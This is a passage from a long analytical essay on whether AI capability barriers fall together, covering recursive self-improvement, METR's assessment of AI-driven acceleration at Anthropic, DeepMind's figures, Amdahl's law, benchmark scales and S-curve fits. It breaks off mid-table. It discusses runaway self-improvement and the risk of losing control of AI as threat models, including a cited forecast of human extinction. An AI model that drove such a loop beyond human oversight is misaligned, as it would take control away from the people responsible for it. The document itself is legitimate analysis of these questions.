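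The fourth prediction is harder to grade. METR's November 2026 update fits the forecast, since it reported steady gains on checkable tasks but no useful AI-designed evaluations. *A Bear Case* also said that models would reliably fail outside the tasks they had trained on. But in the study by Mertens and colleagues, most of AI's answers were good enough to use without edits, and many of the assignments had no answer that a computer could check.

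Ruthenis wrote that if AI solved mathematics, the consequences would be impossible to estimate and the rest of the forecast might be invalid. The essay did not define "solved", and P versus NP is still open. But the proofs of 2026 come close enough to meeting that condition that, by the essay's own standard, its remaining predictions deserve less weight than they did.

The undecided prediction is less reassuring than the name "bear case" suggests. Ruthenis thought that only a few insights were missing, perhaps 5 to 15 years' worth, and that whoever found them might need to change existing models only slightly. By default, Ruthenis wrote, everyone would die less than a year later. In this forecast the barriers share a cause, so they hold for years and then fall together.

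## The view that AI research on AI brings down the remaining barriers together

Ruthenis expected people to find the missing insights, but AI might find them first. Once AI does part of AI research, better models arrive sooner and do a larger part of the next round, so every barrier that research can remove falls earlier. This is *research feedback*, which AI companies usually call recursive self-improvement. It could remove barriers that have nothing technical in common at about the same time. For example, a model's poor taste and its failure to notice a faulty experiment could disappear in the same year just because the labs did several years' worth of research that year.

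Strong feedback would make the barriers fall closer and closer together even if they were evenly spaced in difficulty. If one barrier falls every twelve months at today's pace, and each equal step in ability then takes 76% as long as the one before (one published estimate of the effect), the next barriers fall about 12, 9, 7, 5 and 4 months apart. The first two gaps could easily be mistaken for ordinary progress.

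### How the loop works

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes a feedback loop with two steps. First, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research. That workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge it again. The paper concentrates on feedback through software because labs can put improved software to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

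AI could provide a very large research workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. A model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so this computing power is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. The calculation assumes AI that is as good as an expert and costs no more to run than today's models.

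AI already does a growing share of AI research and development. At Anthropic, it wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Naam points out that Anthropic still recorded no research tasks that AI completed without any human involvement.

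### When feedback accelerates and when it fades

A larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Economists describe the net effect with the *returns to research effort*, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

Imagine that AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, so

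time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

The table starts from a first doubling that takes six months.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the first four doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 6, 12, 24, 48 |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and fades when r is below 1.

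Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. Averaging the underlying figures, they calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast after about 17 months. Their formula also implies infinite progress less than two months later. They accept that this is impossible, so the end of the schedule is not credible.

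The estimates of r are also uncertain, and for two of the three fields the range of plausible values extends below 1. Computing power grew quickly during the years the estimates cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most of them leave out improvements that labs make after a model's main training, which would make the estimates too low.

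### What METR found inside Anthropic

Four METR researchers spent about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their assessment at length. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power it used for training, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, figures on code output, staff surveys and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. The researchers also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

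METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speedup.

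METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start it, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for an earlier model from a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These estimates come from interviews and informal polls, and METR found them hard to interpret.

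Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell how much. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Mother Jones'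 *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether an organisation that depends on Anthropic's cooperation can act as a check on it.

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores as showing a smaller acceleration. Anthropic trained its Mythos model in a much bigger run than earlier ones, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, since its acceleration looks smaller when measured against their models than against its own earlier ones. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

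Even a true doubling of the rate would not by itself show that progress is in a runaway loop. If ability now rises at a constant 20 points a year instead of 10, barriers that would have fallen a year apart will keep falling six months apart. A runaway loop requires the rate to keep rising. METR thought this might already be happening and saw no bottleneck likely to stop it within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

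Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration at roughly two years of progress in one year. In August, the company said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from the company's private figures. In November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, partly because of what it expected from its next models.

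### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from the doubling how much AI must be helping each researcher.

Models improve because labs use more training compute and find better algorithms. METR had ruled out faster growth in compute, so the algorithms must account for all the extra progress. If each source used to supply half of the progress, the algorithms' contribution has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5 for the total to double from 1 to 2, so algorithms are improving three times as fast. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they are improving 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

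Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. In her simple economic model, the pace of discovery then rises with the square root of labour, so AI has to multiply researchers' labour by between 4 and 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the present figure to perhaps 10. Cotra compares this to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside.

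If these gains compound, each better model speeds up the researchers more and brings the next model sooner. Cotra's naive extrapolation of this process reaches superintelligence within a year.

"Naive" is Cotra's own word, and the labour figure could easily be wrong. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, tripling the pace of discovery would take about five times the labour instead of nine. Staff's estimate of 12 is close to Cotra's 10, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity. On Cotra's assumptions, a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the overall pace of progress. A hundredfold increase would multiply it by about 5.5 if half of the original progress came from algorithms, and by less once ideas got harder to find. Her one-year date therefore requires AI's contribution to grow enormously within months.

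### Google DeepMind's figures

A few weeks before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarises the figures from the lab's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's working code. The share of code changes that staff handed entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, but people still had to work on the other 88%. They also remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

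DeepMind's internal index, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month after. The difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, and DeepMind attributed this to more investment and computing power.

The later rate is 30% higher than the earlier one, which matches the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. A few months of data are not enough to tell whether the increase is real, so DeepMind's report does little to rule out a small acceleration, though it is better evidence against a doubling.

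By the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was giving a different account. He told the Financial Times that using AI to help build AI had sped up the lab's development and led to its recent gains, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, adds that Kavukcuoglu intends to keep people overseeing the process because of the risk of losing control. Neither article reports a measurement that supports his claim, and he had new products to promote. But one of those products, Gemini 4 Neon, came out after the October report, so the report and his claim about recent months could both be right.

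### Is the loop strong enough?

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, and superhuman AI in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as formal mathematics. But he doubts that AI will run away to general superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

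Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find a smaller shortfall in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They calculate that AI progress would accelerate without more staff or computing power if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents, though they think this figure has been increasing. Over ten points, gains of 15% per point would roughly quadruple productivity, while gains of 9% would multiply it by about 2.4.

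On these figures, the loop has 60% of the strength needed for runaway progress. Each unit of progress leads to another 0.6 of a unit, which leads to 0.36 more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 units. Progress therefore settles at a faster pace. A loop of this strength could produce roughly the doubling seen at Anthropic.

Naam's estimate is harder to reconcile with METR's. A loop with a tenth to a fifth of the necessary strength would make progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast, which is below METR's range. This comparison is rough, because Naam may measure strength differently, the effects take time to build up, and AI was not the only cause of Anthropic's acceleration. But if METR is roughly right, the loop is probably stronger than Naam thinks.

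### The tasks left to people

Newman's argument that the slowest barriers set the pace also applies inside an AI lab, where the tasks left to people limit how much AI can speed up the rest. Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 90% of AI research infinitely fast and people do the remaining 10% at their old pace, research as a whole goes ten times as fast.

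In a July note, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold increase in code output by Anthropic's researchers meant for their work as a whole. If their other work was the bottleneck, AI must have sped up their coding at least 23 times, but their work as a whole only 2.75 times. Amdahl's law gives the same overall speedup for someone who used to spend two-thirds of the day coding and now codes 23 times as fast.

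Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division of labour, but AI keeps taking over more tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a lab in which the human share of the work keeps shrinking. The model assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length, which grows with METR's time horizons. Tadepalli uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people start with 10% of the work, one doubling cuts their share to 4% and raises the law's limit on the overall speedup from 10 times to 25 times. A second doubling raises it to about 60 times.

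Tadepalli finds that a runaway loop requires two things. AI has to take over human tasks quickly enough, and it has to become efficient enough for the same chips to do all the tasks it takes over. Each requirement has its own returns, r, which must exceed 1. The central estimate of r is 3.45 for taking over tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, which Tadepalli warns is not the probability of a runaway loop. Efficiency had the lower r in 80% of simulations, so in this model the loop is more likely to stop because AI researchers need too much compute than because some tasks still need people.

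This is a good reply to the simple version of Amdahl's law, but it relies heavily on task length as a measure of how hard a task is for AI. Task length is a poor predictor of AI's success in much office work, and the same could be true of research. Deciding which experiment to run may take a person ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a month of programming. If people had to keep doing 2% of the work for reasons like this, research could never go more than 50 times as fast.

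But even a much lower limit on the speedup would allow several barriers to fall close together. If research went ten times as fast for a year, labs would do a decade's worth of work in that year, which could be enough to remove many of the remaining barriers. So although Amdahl's law is a strong argument against infinite progress, it is a much weaker argument against this kind of clustering.

### Limits from computing power and data

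Tadepalli's model does not include the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while final training runs took 10%. If the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't, each researcher has less computing power for testing ideas. Chan and colleagues report that software feedback alone could not produce runaway progress if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that much. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in a large model, but researchers have already made some useful predictions from very small experiments.

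Training also takes time, and the longest runs can last three months or more. A lab that needed a new run of that length for every generation could finish only about four in sequence each year, however many ideas its AI produced. The lab could partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can create new training data by attempting problems, then learn from which attempts succeed. AI research partly shares this advantage, because an agent can change a training method and test whether the resulting model is better.

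AI may also speed up only some parts of building a model. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause temporary "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of reaching some level of ability, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would halve the total cost, but AI could reduce the cost no further until it could improve the other process. Several barriers might fall during the spurt, but the rest would remain when it ended.

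### Barriers that faster AI research cannot remove quickly

AI research on AI should help most with barriers that AI can work on entirely by computer, with a quick test of success. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, needs only the abilities that help with that research. Those abilities could improve faster, perhaps along with mathematics and coding, while the broader abilities that matter to the economy improve at their old pace. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it does not show that AI's taste or its ability to run a business is improving twice as fast.

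Overcoming some barriers requires evidence from the physical world. In biology, experiments can be slow, expensive and hard to interpret. Suppose a medical treatment takes two years to design and three years to test on patients. If AI made the design work ten times as fast, the total would fall from 5 years to 3.2. Making it a hundred times as fast would save only about another two months. Better AI could still save years by choosing a treatment that passes its first trial, but it could not shorten a test of whether patients stay well for three years.

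The same problem affects robots that must learn by handling real objects and driverless cars that must encounter rare situations on real roads. Better simulations and AI that learns from fewer examples would help with both. New chip factories take years to build, which delays feedback through hardware. Even if AI were better than people at everything, scientific experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulators' approval would still hold it up, and weak links in the wider economy would slow its effects further.

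These delays may slow defences more than threats. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

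## How to tell a sudden collapse from steady progress

Researchers first argued about sudden progress when they asked a narrower question, whether language models gain abilities abruptly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from smaller models. In one of their examples, arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost no problems right until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then did much better.

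A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring could create the jumps. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

Suppose six models, each ten times larger than the last, solve arithmetic problems with ten-digit answers. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, and errors in different digits are independent.

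| Model | Single digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 99% | 90.4% |

Accuracy per digit rises by nine or ten points from each model to the next. Accuracy on whole answers stays below 3% for the first three models, then jumps by almost 56 points between the last two. A short test exaggerates the jump because, on 100 questions, the first model has about a 90% chance of getting everything wrong, so it would seem to have no ability.

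When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sharp jumps became smooth improvements. They also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

The jump is still real for anyone who needs the whole answer. A bank, for example, cannot use an account number with only nine of its ten digits correct. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many of these jumps in results did not require a sudden change in the model.

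Later studies found that scoring does not explain every sudden jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tests, models stayed at the level of random guessing until their error in predicting text during training fell below a particular value, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that extra training on a task made the jump appear in smaller models. In some cases, the researchers could use this to predict the jump in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

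The last column of the table can also look like a slowdown. Most of the improvement in percentage points comes at the end, but the score grows sixfold at the first step and only 2.6-fold at the last. Researchers face the same choice between absolute and relative change when they measure the progress of AI as a whole.

### Points and hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the 50% time horizon for several leading models. The table gives two growth rates calculated from four of those estimates.

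| Model | Released | Time horizon | Minutes gained per month since the model above | Doublings per month since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 1.7 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 18 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 90 | 0.33 |

Measured in minutes, progress became about fifty times as fast. Measured in doublings, it became about twice as fast.

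On the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress in the later part of the same period looks like a straight line. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. At that rate, it rose about 16 points between the releases of o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, while the horizon became 18 times as long. Many people on social media panicked in May 2026 when METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours. Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far off trend on Epoch's index.

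The two scales can differ this much because METR's time horizon is roughly the exponential of Epoch's index. METR uses the same logistic formula as Epoch, but measures a model's ability by the logarithm of its 50% horizon and a task's difficulty by the logarithm of its length.

On the figures above, the horizon doubles with about every four points on the index, so a gain of 14 points a year would lengthen it about elevenfold a year. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* puts the actual growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

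Hours don't measure ability directly, although they seem the more natural unit because they exist outside the test. If they did, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of under five hours, to Opus 4.6 three months later would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computer to Opus 4.5. Similarly, a student may need a week for a proof that a mathematician finishes in an hour, but few people would conclude that the mathematician is forty times as clever.

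Index points are equal in size only because the formula assumes that each point adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on a given test. An exponential version of the index would predict exactly the same scores, just as ExpElo predicts the same chess results as Elo, so the scores can't be used to tell which version is right.

The choice of scale doesn't change the dates on which barriers fall, so anyone can check whether barriers fall close together without using a scale, if they fix the list of barriers and the pass marks in advance.

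A sharp break in a trend also remains when ability is measured on a different scale. Let A(t) be ability at time t, and let f(A) be the same ability on another scale. By the chain rule, the growth rate on the new scale is f′(A) × A′(t). If f is smooth, f′(A) is the same just before and just after the break, so a rate that triples on one scale triples on the other. A gradual bend may only reflect the choice of scale, because changing the scale can turn a straight line into a curve. A sharp break is therefore much better evidence of a real change than a curve that gradually steepens.

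### Epoch's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. The others included a line with one bend and separate lines for two kinds of model.

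A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on scores from the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether removing a single model, or a tenth of the data, would change which curve did best.

Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration, and the fourth, WeirdML, showed none. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Epoch AI places the change in 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, but gives no exact date because its test groups models by type rather than by release date.

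Several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so the test cannot show whether progress moved once to a faster pace or is still speeding up. Barriers would keep falling at shorter and shorter intervals only if progress continued to speed up.

The break could also come partly from the tests. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with much longer ones. Tasks with many steps separate models more sharply, as whole answers did in the arithmetic example, but METR's formula gives each model a single slope for all tasks. Steady improvement could therefore look faster once models reached the longer tasks. Epoch's index has a similar problem if the benchmarks added around 2024 happened to suit reasoning models. f itself would then have a kink, and the two measures could show the same break without confirming each other.

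WeirdML, a single test rather than several combined, gives this explanation only weak support. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. It also allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be limited to programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

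Other figures suggest faster progress without a sudden leap. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that METR's horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, which is about 50% faster than the historical rate. He had thought much larger training runs could plausibly produce very fast progress that year, but they brought no very large jumps. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's index, though the two combine different tests.

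Whether progress looks sudden or steady can also depend on which models are counted. Thezvi points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but that its unreleased models do not fit this pattern.

### The S-curve that was meant to flatten

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's data to argue that progress might soon stop. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025.

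A curve of this kind levels off at twice its midpoint height. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint, with a horizon then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passes close to GPT-5's horizon, it must level off below about four and a half hours.

The simple curve failed almost immediately. METR had already published a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared. Two weeks after the paper, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Lee notes that the plausible range for that model was 5 to 66 hours, but even the low end is above the curve's ceiling. Mythos then reached about 16 hours.

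The S-curve had seemed to fit well because Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% added 256 to the total error, while missing GPT-4's four-minute horizon by half added only 4, so the last few models determined the shape of the curve. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early models as much weight as late ones. Measured in minutes, the S-curve had less than a tenth of the error of METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because METR did not fit its curve to minimise error in minutes.

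Their second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for the benefit it gets from reasoning. Basic ability passed its midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. METR's November update, which added much longer tasks, found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. This is also evidence against the second model, but it is weaker because only about one doubling time had passed since July.

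Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and did not present either curve as a firm forecast. Their mathematics supports a version of that claim. If overall ability is the product of several S-curves, it grows exponentially at first. Growth slows a little each time one component passes its midpoint, and stops after the last one does. Exponential growth continues only if new components keep arriving. A long, smooth trend can therefore consist of separate breakthroughs, and past smoothness does not guarantee that another will come in time.

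It is also impossible to tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will flatten. Suppose two curves start out along the same exponential, but one has a ceiling of 10 hours and the other a ceiling of 100. When the exponential reaches one hour, the first curve is at 55 minutes and the second at 59. No horizon measurement is precise enough to tell them apart. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting S-curves, and adds that it had seen no sign of growth slowing.

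Long time horizons have since become harder to measure. Opus 4.6's range of 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using, so one surprising model near the top of the chart is poor evidence that progress has either stalled or suddenly sped up.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. People could solve all of them, but the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The foundation verified both scores. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

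The standard setup gives the fairest comparison over time. With that setup, the newer models account for about 70 points of Astra's rise. Adapting the setup added the last 30 without a new model. Those 30 points were *untapped ability*, meaning something the model could already do but nobody had yet asked for in the right way. This split is approximate, because the March models might also have scored higher with a setup adapted to them.

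Percentages understate how much the setup might matter. If we treat the score as a success rate, the rise from 1% to 70.3% is 5.5 in log-odds. Going from 70.3% to 99% would add another 3.7, and a perfect score has no finite log-odds.

Even without the adapted setup, the climb from 1% to 70.3% in eight months was very fast. At 14 points a year, the Epoch index would rise by about nine points in that time. For scores to climb that much over nine points, the test's slope would have to be about 0.58, almost three times the slope Epoch found for the original ARC-AGI. Either this test has an unusually sharp threshold, or models improved at such puzzles much faster than they improved in general. Labs could have caused that faster improvement by training on similar puzzles.

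Benchmark scores often stay flat and then rise steeply because of how people build the tests. A test that current models can already pass is of little use, so designers look for tasks that models fail. Scores on a new benchmark therefore usually start near the bottom, and they climb steeply if models later pass it. Ten charts with this shape would be weak evidence that underlying ability moves in bursts, because the tests were chosen for their low starting scores.

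When this barrier fell also depends on the setup. By the standard of matching people on every puzzle, it fell in November with the adapted setup but had not fallen with the ordinary one. A better setup could bring down several barriers at once if overcoming them all required the same tool or form of memory.

### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

In November 2026, Naam compared benchmark-based forecasts with the length of task that AI can do inside OpenAI and Google. The forecasts convert scores on Epoch's index into METR time horizons, which gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

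The gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold when the forecasts use the same models as the companies' data, which is a fairer comparison. Naam finds gaps of 111-fold and 114-fold for the scenario *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of rapid progress towards superintelligence.

OpenAI's own report gives success rates for groups of tasks, which allow a rough check. The check assumes that success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, and that a typical task in each group sits at the middle of the group's range on that scale, at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Two success rates are then enough to calculate the horizons.

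| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.0 times |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
| 50% horizon (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The calculated 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so that figure is believable, but it is not precise. The calculation extends a line drawn through tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If success in the longer group had been 32% instead of 35%, the horizon would be 28 minutes. With the steeper slope of the March data, it would be 36 minutes, which would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to a still large gap of about elevenfold.

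Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The table supports this at 80% success, but less clearly at 50%. A horizon that doubled every four months would grow 3.4-fold over seven months. The calculated 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. On these numbers, OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones, though the calculation behind the claim about short tasks is shakier.

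OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The figures could rise if researchers learn which tasks agents do well and hand over more of those, or fall if they trust agents with harder ones.

Google's side is harder to check. Google DeepMind's staff hand a small share of code changes entirely to agents, which fits Naam's picture of limited independence, but we can't convert that share into a task length.

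Part of the gap comes from differences in how task length is measured. METR bases its times on skilled people who are new to the task, and says these probably overestimate how long an expert would need. OpenAI's estimates are for work in its own research environment. If a researcher who knows the code is five times as fast as a newcomer, a 33-fold gap falls to less than sevenfold. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a research task at OpenAI may fail because the request was vague or the agent lacked access to a system. If a fifth of tasks failed for such reasons regardless of length, no model could succeed on more than 80% of them.

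A constant gap would delay AI's effects without making them more gradual. If horizons double every four months, AI inside a company would reach a given task length about 20 months after the forecast with a 33-fold gap, or 14 months after with an elevenfold gap. A widening gap would be much stronger evidence that slow barriers determine the pace. OpenAI's figures through 2027, reported for both short and long tasks, could show whether the gap is constant or widening.

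### What each view predicts

Success rates can give early warning that a barrier is about to fall if people test often enough. With a slope like ARC-AGI's and 14 points of progress a year, the success rate rises from 1% to 50% in about 1.6 years and from 0.1% to 50% in about 2.4. A lab that makes 1,000 attempts at a task instead of 100 could therefore notice the first successes about nine months earlier. The warning is less reliable for software tasks like METR's, because a model usually either passes a given task every time or fails it every time.

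Real-world use can jump while success rates climb at a moderate pace. In October 2026 the average OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double. Usage is an imperfect sign of usefulness, since a company with plenty of computing power may run many agents whose work it discards. TechRadar also notes that more research activity does not by itself show that science is progressing faster.

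None of these observations alone separates all five views. The first two views in the table both predict that ability rises steadily and the effect comes suddenly, and they differ mainly in the results they predict when someone tests the parts of a job. The research feedback view differs most clearly from the others in predicting that the pace keeps rising, so the single break Epoch AI found in 2024 is not enough to establish it. The doubling at Anthropic would be a second break, and a third would be hard to explain under the other views.

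| View | Trend in underlying ability | Spacing of falls | Success rates before a fall | Real-world use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress crosses thresholds | Steady | Follows the spacing of difficulties, so clusters occur only where difficulties are close | Near zero for a long time, then a steep climb | Jumps for one task after another |
| One missing part holds back the whole | Steady for most parts, with one far behind | No general tendency to cluster | High on most parts, near zero on the whole job | Jumps when the last part works |
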